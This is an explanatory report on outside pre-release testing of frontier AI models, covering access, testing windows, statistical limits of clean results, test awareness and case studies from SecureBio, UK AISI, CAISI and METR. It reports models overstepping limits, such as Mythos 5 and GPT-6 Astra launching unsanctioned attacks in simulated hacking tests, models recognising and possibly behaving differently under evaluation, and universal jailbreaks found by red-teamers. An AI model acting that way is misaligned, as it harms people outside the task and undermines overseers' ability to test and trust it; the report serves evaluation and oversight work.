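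The suggested uses for each level are not fully clear. Charnock and colleagues recommend AL3 when a release decision depends on the evaluation. Because influencing that decision is a main purpose of pre-release testing, the recommendation, read literally, would put many frontier launches at AL3. The paper also says AL1 leaves too little time to rerun tests or design new ones, even though its table sets the same 20-day minimum for AL1 and AL2. That description fits the time testers usually get better than it fits the 20-day minimum.

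More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. Log-probabilities let testers get a precise result from fewer samples, which helps when time is short. Fuller information about the model can help testers interpret their results faster, though it is less useful if they have no time to read it. Charnock and colleagues caution that this kind of substitution has limits. A tester with the whole training dataset but only black-box access to the model may still miss a backdoor.

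### Keeping the model secure

Developers reasonably worry about leaks, but they can let testers inspect a model without giving them a copy. Casper and colleagues suggest a research API that would let testers run almost any analysis on the developer's servers while preventing them from copying the weights. Testers could also build their tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is still an open research problem.

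Testers could do the most sensitive work at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Developers could also bind testers to secrecy by contract, as companies do with financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies constantly recruit from one another.

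The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, has gone into more detail about what could go wrong. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), it consulted 39 experts, including people from AI companies and evaluation organisations. The framework lists seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
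- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- compromise of a tester's login details
- access that persists when it should have ended

Hurel and colleagues rate the severity of each risk for six types of access, which range from sending simple queries to accessing the model's internals, its training data and the computers it runs on. They propose technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assign each one to the developer, the evaluator or both. The controls follow established security principles such as "least privilege", which gives testers only the access their work requires, and "time-bound access", which ends that access on a set date. For example, someone measuring how often a model refuses harmful requests might need an account that expires after the last test, but would not need the model's weights.

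Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in emphasising what outsiders might leak. But a detailed list of risks and remedies makes it harder for a developer to refuse access on vague security grounds. A developer worried about stolen logins, for example, can ask for better login protection.

Evaluators also keep some information from developers. Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that outsiders can't fully trust an evaluation if the evaluator has no privacy from the developer. One reason is that a developer that can see the questions could train its model to answer them. To guard against this, SecureBio keeps one set of tasks entirely to itself and regularly checks whether models do worse on it than on the tasks it has shared. It also withholds solutions and reports only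 summary scores, so developers can't tell which tasks a model failed.

### What AEF-1 asks of evaluators

Evaluators have begun to set their own conditions. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published AEF-1, a standard setting minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Its 26 authors include the forum's chair, Conrad Stosz of the research non-profit Transluce, and Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. SecureBio helped develop the standard, and NPR reports that several evaluation organisations have adopted it voluntarily.

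AEF-1 calls for evaluators to have enough technical access to assess what they are testing. Where relevant, this includes the model's standing instructions, facts about its training, the developer's earlier test results and known vulnerabilities. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well. The standard also lists questions for evaluators to answer publicly about the conditions of their work and their conflicts of interest.

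SecureBio has published an account of how it meets the standard. It discloses which configurations of a model it tested, how long it had access, who paid and whether its access was adequate. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see the report before publication and can mark confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove a result for being unfavourable. If SecureBio leaves something out, it tells readers whether this materially affects its conclusions.

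A voluntary standard for evaluators cannot make a developer provide more access or more time. An evaluator that receives too little can turn down the work, or do what it can and disclose the shortfall. SecureBio's disclosure about GPT-6 Astra was useful because the public would probably not otherwise know how short the test was.

### How much time testers get

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio disclosed that it received four, spread over six calendar days, and that it had reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, five times what SecureBio received. The EU Code also treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

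Such short windows are common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Even an evaluator that started testing the day it got notice would have at most ten working days. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. In 2025 the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week, and UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for covert scheming, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of these tests lasted long enough to qualify for AL1.

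Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators given three weeks or less can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities. Evaluators can run existing benchmarks and try known jailbreaks in that time, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat a failed run. Rushed evaluators can make a model look safer than it is by missing an ability, or more dangerous than it is by misreading a result they had no time to check.

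SecureBio's later assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra included multiple-choice questions, longer tasks such as reproducing a published biological AI tool, a test of refusals, and sessions in which virologists questioned the model. A computer can run the multiple-choice questions overnight, but the longer tasks may need debugging, and the virologists can work only so many hours a day. A tester with only four days would be tempted to cut these slower parts, which reveal the most about whether the model could help with real laboratory work.

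A short window also leaves little time to test whether a fix works. SecureBio first had access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. A week later OpenAI supplied updated versions, one of which fixed a weakness in the model's refusals that SecureBio had reported. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November. With only four working days, as with GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio might have worked faster, but its access would have ended on 29 October, before OpenAI had made the updated versions.

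Testers may also have to leave some questions until after the release. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio evaluated the model's biology safeguards only after OpenAI had given the model to a limited group of users. The risk was smaller than it would have been in a general release.

Daniel Kokotajlo blames the short windows on developers' bargaining power, which he says lets them almost dictate terms. This is plausible, since evaluators need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model and the developer has a launch date to meet. But longer windows have a technical drawback, because developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch. An evaluator that starts 20 business days earlier may test a version that differs from the released one. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI dealt with this by giving SecureBio an early variant and then updated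 ones. SecureBio had 15 weekdays of access, but had the updated versions for only the last six.

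## What test results can prove about a released model

Tests cover only a tiny sample of what a released model will do for millions of users, and that sample might differ from real use in ways that matter. This would be true even if an outside tester had months with the model, full access to it and permission to publish every prompt and reply for anyone to check, and the developer then released exactly the same model.

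### How much a clean result proves

Take a test of n conversations in which the model never gives a harmful reply, and let p be its true failure rate. If the conversations are independent, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want to know how high p could be before a clean run became implausible, and they usually draw the line at a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate. Drug safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

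If a model completes 10,000 test conversations without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion conversations would include 300,000 failures. There could also be none, and the test can't distinguish between the two. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion, testers would need three billion conversations without a failure.

The figure of 300,000 depends on the test conversations being a random sample of ordinary use. If all 10,000 were requests for help with a weapon, the 0.03% would apply only to such requests, which are a small share of the billion.

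A test that finds no failures is better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model fails 1% of the time, a test with 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of finding no failures. If the model fails once in 10,000 times, the test needs about 30,000 prompts to get the chance that low. The largest of the eight public test sets Kaur examined has 2,100. Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, concludes that safety benchmarks are informative, but that developers should state which failure rates their tests could have detected.

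### Why 10,000 replies may count as 1,800

The rule of three needs independent trials. Testers often send a model the same prompt several times because its replies vary, but replies to one prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If there are n replies in total, m for each prompt, and the correlation between replies to the same prompt is ρ, the effective sample size is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose testers send 1,000 prompts ten times each, and the correlation ρ is 0.5. The 10,000 replies count as 10,000/5.5, or about 1,800, independent replies. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to about 0.17%. Sending each prompt 100 times would hardly help, because at this correlation each prompt counts as at most two independent replies. Writing new prompts would help much more. Kaur cautions that using the effective sample size in the rule of three is only an approximation, and recommends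 a statistical model that handles the correlation directly.

The correlation can be much higher than 0.5. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each rule, and the correlation between questions on the same rule is about 0.9, so the whole benchmark gives only as much information as about 130 independent questions. It isn't a safety test, but Kaur notes that safety benchmarks also contain many prompts built from the same templates.

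Readers often can't make this correction because developers leave out the numbers it requires. In its model card for Claude 2, an early model, Anthropic reported harmful replies to four of 328 prompts. It had collected five replies to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. Kaur looked at nine public disclosures and found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

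Forecasting from a small test can partly replace an enormous sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful reply, even when the chance was tiny. They found that the risk from the worst prompts grows predictably with the number of prompts, so they could fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test and extend it. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000. For misuse, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of trouble, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the real ones.

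### Abilities that a test fails to bring out

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't bring that ability out. Elicitation is what evaluators call bringing out a model's full ability. One of the simplest ways to do this is to let the model work for longer by allowing it to process more tokens.

The token limit in a test can make a large difference to the result. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a hacking task can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, for a model to complete it 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate was about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. The models solved around 8% of the hacking tasks only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens, so a tester using the 2.5 million limit would have reported that the models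 couldn't do them.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying experiments, which covered seven benchmarks. In the hacking tests, the models received feedback on whether each attempt had succeeded and could try again. This is fairly realistic, since a hacker usually knows whether a break-in worked. It would be less realistic in biology, where an experiment can take weeks. On HealthBench, the test of medical advice, every model's score levelled off within the usual token budget, so extra tokens made little difference.

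A low score is the strongest evidence of a model's limits when testers have raised the budget and the score has stopped rising. UK AISI now tests at several budgets for this reason. A developer that reports results at only one budget should at least state that budget.

### From a chatbot to an agent

Many models now work as agents, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and taking many steps without a person approving each one. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, the user can decide what to do with it, but an agent may already have acted. More steps also mean more chances to fail. If each action had an independent 0.03% chance of going wrong, an agent that took 1,000 actions per task would make at least one mistake in about 26% of tasks.

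Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for watching it act. In a UK AISI hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Mythos 5 would have scored well on a test made up of such questions. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

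The original test also shows that a small sample can reveal a common failure. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would be roughly 10% to 36%, and even 10% would be alarming. But the safeguards against hacking were off, so the rate could be very different for an agent that books flights with those safeguards on.

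### Models that recognise a test

Fable 5.2's suspicion of being tested makes its behaviour in use harder to predict, and other developers' models can recognise tests too. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

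This experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. It didn't measure whether they consider the possibility unprompted or behave differently as a result. Other researchers have looked for changes in behaviour by altering models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that this changed how safely the models behaved, but that the size and direction of the change varied between models.

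Testers can't rely on models to mention when they suspect a test. The same paper cites UK AISI's tests of two Claude models. When asked after a task, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6, so anyone who counted only those mentions would have concluded that test awareness was falling.

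Test awareness can also make behaviour worse. In the recreated hacking tests, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes nothing is real. This is sensible, because a model that can mistake real people for simulated ones could do so after release.

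Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because it looks the same whether a model is better trained or more aware that it is being tested. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explains the improvement.

More realistic tests may help. Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built simulated tasks that none of the models they tested could reliably distinguish from real use. Testers may have to keep improving such simulations as models get better at spotting them. Testers with white-box access could also examine a model's internal activity. In all six models studied in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could use that activity to separate test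 prompts from real ones with some success.

### Leaked and unrepresentative questions

Contamination may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra did so much better on a public set of software flaws than on newer ones. To reduce this risk, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends in its *Best Practice* guidance that evaluators keep questions or answers private. This conflicts with public verification, because a test that a developer publishes for everyone to check becomes less reliable for the next model, which may have trained on it.

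Even test questions that no model has seen may be quite unlike what people ask. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. By two measures, the test prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to the real requests. They may still be good tests of misuse, because the real requests came from ordinary users, and attackers may write prompts much more like those in the benchmarks. No large public collection of real attacks exists for comparison.

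The mismatch does limit what a clean result can prove. The rule of three applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. If a model refuses 10,000 blunt requests for bomb instructions, that puts no limit on how often it would help someone who spread the same request over a long, friendly conversation.

### What counts as a right answer in an ethics test

Ethics tests depend on someone's rules for a good reply, and reasonable people may want different rules. If a user who has fallen out with her sister asks a chatbot whether she was right, and it agrees with her, one grader may call the reply sycophantic (flattering at the expense of honesty) while another may call it supportive. Even if the graders agree about everything in the reply, they may disagree about how a chatbot should treat people.

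Tests of bias raise similar problems. Some questions in the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering leave out the information needed to answer them, so the correct response is that one can't tell. A model could get all of these right and still write weaker job references for women than for men. A test of job references might therefore rank models differently, and neither ranking would be correct for bias in general.

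The goal of refusing harmful requests can conflict with the goal of answering harmless ones. Models score higher on AdvBench when they refuse harmful requests, while XSTest includes 250 harmless requests to identify models that refuse too much. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on AdvBench and fail all 250 harmless requests on XSTest.

The wording of a question can affect results as much as the choice of test. In Li and colleagues' study of test awareness, GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of the interactions in two benchmarks as tests when asked about the motive behind them, but more than 89% when asked where they came from. Bias and sycophancy are at least as hard to define as test awareness, so similar disagreements are likely when researchers measure them.

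Developers often use AI models to grade replies, and the International Network advises checking these graders against human judgements. For a test of flattery, the developer must first decide whose judgements to use. Running the AI grader many times doesn't remove the need to choose. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings from the same model were worth only one to two independent ratings. A grader that misclassifies ordinary politeness as flattery will probably do so all ten times. It would be more useful to apply several sets of grading rules and publish how far the results differ.

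### The dispute over evaluation science

Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments of AI models as "pseudoscience". Eastland also reports that Trump's officials distrusted the politics of many evaluators, some of whom have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. Those ties may be a reason to look closely at which tests an evaluator chooses, but they don't make the results wrong.

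Some evaluators test their own methods, which is a reason not to call their work "pseudoscience". UK AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. When it raised the token limit, it found that the trend for the past year's models was about 60% steeper, and it published the finding.

Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. Tests have more sources of variation as they broaden from a single model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together. "It's a mess," she said. The sevenfold difference that UK AISI got by changing one setting suggests she is right about how unstable results can be.

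Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, says evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about safety. He has an interest in saying so because he represents evaluators, but he also admits that it is hard to know at any given time whether the evaluations are sufficient. Alex Mallen, despite his doubts about how far results generalise, thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on tasks, they aren't doing it to serve a longer-term goal. Such evidence may not last, though. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to test how they behave when they think nobody is watching.

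These people disagree less than their language suggests, because few evaluators claim they can certify a model as safe. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) said the science was too new for that, but argued that independent tests could still verify companies' claims and help them improve their safeguards. That is still a fair description, because tests have become better at finding faults but models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested.

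### What outsiders can fix by repeating a test

Outsiders who rerun a developer's test can catch mistakes such as the wrong setting that spoiled OpenAI's health scores. They can also reduce the effect of chance by collecting several replies to each prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that one reply per prompt gave the wrong verdict on about 7.5% of prompts for a small Llama model, and that at least three replies were needed for 95% reliability. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), however, estimates improved little after 20 to 50 replies per prompt.

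Repeating a test can't correct its flaws. A second tester who copies the method will get the same misleading result if the token limit is too low, the model recognises the prompts, or the grading rules are poor. Outsiders can often contribute more by designing a different test than by repeating the original.

A new attempt by skilled red-teamers can be especially valuable. Kaur gives the example of a campaign with a 90% chance of breaking an unsafe model and a 10% chance of breaking an acceptable one. If the campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur's example of a fixed benchmark for a rare harm would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it uses, because the testers adapt each prompt to the last reply. A repeat is independent only if different people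 start from scratch, which an outside firm can provide. But the firm must also know how often its methods succeed, which requires trying them on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Developers often build such models but rarely publish the success rates.

Even a huge benchmark provides little reassurance about very rare harms. Suppose a model produces a catastrophic reply either once in 100,000 attempts or half as often, and we don't know which. If 100,000 trials produced no catastrophic replies, the odds of the higher rate would fall by less than half. Kaur argues that developers should admit when a test has this limit and say what other evidence they are relying on.

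## What outside testing has found and changed

The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessment into three functions. Outsiders can confirm a developer's findings by rerunning its tests or checking the reasoning behind its conclusions. They can do what the Forum calls "robustness" assessment, challenging the findings with their own methods. They can also supplement the developer's staff with expertise it lacks, such as knowledge of dangerous viruses. There are published cases of all three, and in several of them the developer changed its safeguards or its documents. The public could confirm much more of this in some cases than in others.

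### SecureBio and GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra led to a fix before release. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and used its own tests, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the model's best performance. OpenAI supplied several variants built on the same checkpoint. One had the separate biological filters turned off but could still refuse requests. Another, which SecureBio calls "railfree", had neither the filters nor the model's own biological safeguards. Others had the full safeguards of the finished product.

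In one test, SecureBio asks models for help evading the screening of DNA orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request even with the filters off, but the first filter-free variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. It sometimes dropped the most dangerous element of a request and helped with the rest. SecureBio warns that a user could apply that help to something harmful.

SecureBio reported this on 30 October. On 6 November, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused every request. SecureBio's final report came a week later, and the release followed on 17 November.

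The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters would probably have stopped an ordinary customer even without the fix. The model's own refusals still matter, because an attacker might get past the filters with a jailbreak, and OpenAI can turn them off for customers it trusts. The fix prompted by SecureBio's finding therefore restored a second layer of protection. A perfect score on the same test leaves some doubt about how general the repair was, because OpenAI knew by then what kind of request had caused the problem. Requests unknown to OpenAI would be a better check.

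SecureBio also tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra knew more than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, but did worse on a test of molecular biology. Its railfree variant scored 69.8% on designing ways around DNA screening, compared with 72.8% for the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio concluded that there was no distinct step change in biological capabilities. A developer can use this finding to help decide whether existing safeguards are still strong enough, but not to judge how good they were to begin with.

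SecureBio published its findings on 2 December, after the release, so readers now have a named outside organisation's account of both the fault and the fix. They can't repeat the comparison because it requires variants that OpenAI has never released.

### When testers cannot check the fix

SecureBio was able to test OpenAI's repair, but UK AISI could not do the same for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak (a method that gets around a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests) that defeated the protections against hacking. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. UK AISI reported that it could not verify the final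 safeguards because of a configuration issue in the version it received.

The public could therefore confirm that the fault had existed but not that OpenAI had fixed it. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, argues that this left everyone relying on OpenAI's word. He accepts that the new safeguards may work and that OpenAI can monitor users and ban suspicious accounts. OpenAI could have removed most of the doubt by giving UK AISI a correctly configured version to test before the launch. Any delay would have been perhaps a few days, since the original attack took six hours to find.

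Sometimes an outsider publishes a bad result and readers can't tell what the developer did about it. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol on both dangerous and harmless biology questions. The model answered 99% of the harmless questions properly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. OpenAI could use that result to strengthen the model's refusals, but to show that it had, it would need to have SecureBio repeat the test and publish the new score.

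### The government testers' findings in 2025

Some of the most productive outside testing has continued across several launches. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf, in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the testers received prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and internal policy guidance. They could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and OpenAI turned off some protections so that the testers could examine the others separately.

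The two teams met roughly once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering changes, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to some by training its filters further. By the end, UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks, but developing them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. A real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing one, but OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers.

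Anthropic gave the two government bodies similar access. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, separate filters meant to catch jailbreaks, before the releases of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several classes of weakness that the testers found before and after deployment. Anthropic patched some of them. In one case it judged that a patch would be too narrow, so it restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of attack. It was still using another finding to improve its defences when it published the account.

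These tests combined two of the Forum's functions. The government teams challenged the safeguards with their own attacks and added to the companies' knowledge of national security and cyberattacks. Deep access made this easier. Anthropic, for example, gave the testers direct access to the filters' scores, so they could see how close an attack was to getting through. But some faults found this way would have been very hard for a criminal to discover, as OpenAI acknowledges, so a count of vulnerabilities overstates how exposed the public product was.

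Most of the detail comes from the companies. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that it had in-depth access, including to non-public tools, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does the same, though it also attributes "concrete security improvements" to CAISI's work. The public can therefore confirm from official sources that the collaboration took place and led to improvements, but has to trust the developers about how serious each weakness was and how well each repair worked. The agencies have a good reason to keep the attacks secret, but they could have published their own judgement of the repairs without describing the attacks.

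### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reasoning

An outsider can also confirm or dispute a developer's conclusions without running new tests. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that there was very little risk that Anthropic's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model secretly weakening safety research or tampering with its successors' training data. Anthropic published the report with reviews by an internal team and by METR.

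METR saw Anthropic's unredacted sabotage risk report, a draft of the internal review and samples of data from earlier alignment tests. It sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on, followed up in writing and interviewed key employees. Among other things, it asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low. It disagreed mainly with Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model could be acting on bad motives without ever writing them down.

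Anthropic revised its report during METR's review. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version lists nine minor and three significant. METR also added some new issues and settled others in conversation, so the difference is not an exact count of repairs. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions of the report and found the redactions reasonable, which gives the public a named reviewer's assurance that the hidden passages don't conceal a weak argument. However, METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist. The review also had no bearing on whether to release Opus 4 and 4.1, because they were already in use.

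METR was more critical in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened that assessment. It also said that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers working before release would not have that evidence, and if they need it to be confident, a rule that release must wait for their confidence could be hard to satisfy.

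Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its employees used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in the report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including results from METR's own tests.

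This review shows that checking the reasoning can catch errors that testing the model would miss, since nobody could have found the miscounted answer by sending prompts to Opus 4.6. METR also published two versions of its review, one of Anthropic's original report and one that anticipated corrections, and advised people to read the first. Readers can therefore see the faults as METR found them, which they couldn't do if only the corrected documents were public.

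OpenAI has used outsiders in a similar way. Before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make them. Few outsiders have the computing power to repeat such experiments, so OpenAI asked reviewers to examine its methods and results over several weeks. It published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This lets readers judge whether the company had good reasons for rejecting its reviewers' advice, and other developers could easily do the same.

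### Results that conflict with the developer's

The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes it as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. UK AISI got a very different result before the release, in simulated hacking exercises where the models could carry out a supply-chain attack (reaching a target by tampering with software it depends on). According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so, though UK AISI gave it fewer tests. GPT-6 Astra sometimes continued even after reasoning that its action was out of scope.

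Both results could be accurate. OpenAI's comparison relied heavily on coding tasks like those its own staff do, while UK AISI studied hacking with the standard safeguards off. UK AISI also cautions that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. Still, the system card's description is too general if the model is nearly five times as likely as its predecessor to launch an unsanctioned attack in one important setting. Outsiders can reveal this kind of problem by choosing different tests.

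Customers did not learn of the conflict at launch. OpenAI released the model on 3 September. UK AISI published its study later that month, on the day OpenAI confirmed it was cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra (Vanguard, *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns*, 2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI had seen the results when it wrote the system card. If it had, it should have mentioned them beside its own claim.

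Outside testers can also appear to disagree for simple reasons. UK AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, taking a median of about 15 hours and $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Yet Mowshowitz notes that Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. The older model had also broken into UK AISI's network in every run it finished, but more slowly and at greater cost. A test that records only success or failure could therefore miss the improvement.

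The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also responded to the break-ins, calling them evidence of "a significant step up" and advising organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. That advice would have been more useful before the launch, although OpenAI's public version has safeguards that UK AISI's version lacked.

Rival developers can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic did this, each running some of its own safety tests with some of the other's external safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they might have been wrong. The models were already on the market, so the results came too late to affect their release,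 but other researchers could try similar tests on the same models. A rival has the skill and computing power to do this work well, but it also has a commercial interest in the result, so its findings are most convincing when they reflect badly on its own models.

### Missed faults and rejected advice

Clear public cases of outside testers missing a serious fault before release are hard to find. The closest is probably ChatGPT Agent. CAISI had early access to it and used the time to learn how the system worked. It found two new vulnerabilities only later, when it attacked the released product. Combined with a weakness in the AI itself, they could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the attack to OpenAI, which fixed the vulnerabilities within one business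 day.

CAISI's experts first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the two vulnerabilities useless to an attacker, but changed their minds after further analysis. A team with only a few days might have stopped at the first conclusion. Customers were using a system with a serious flaw that neither OpenAI's own tests nor an outside team with early access had removed. OpenAI describes the early access as preparation for the later work, so it would be unfair to say that CAISI tested the product and passed it.

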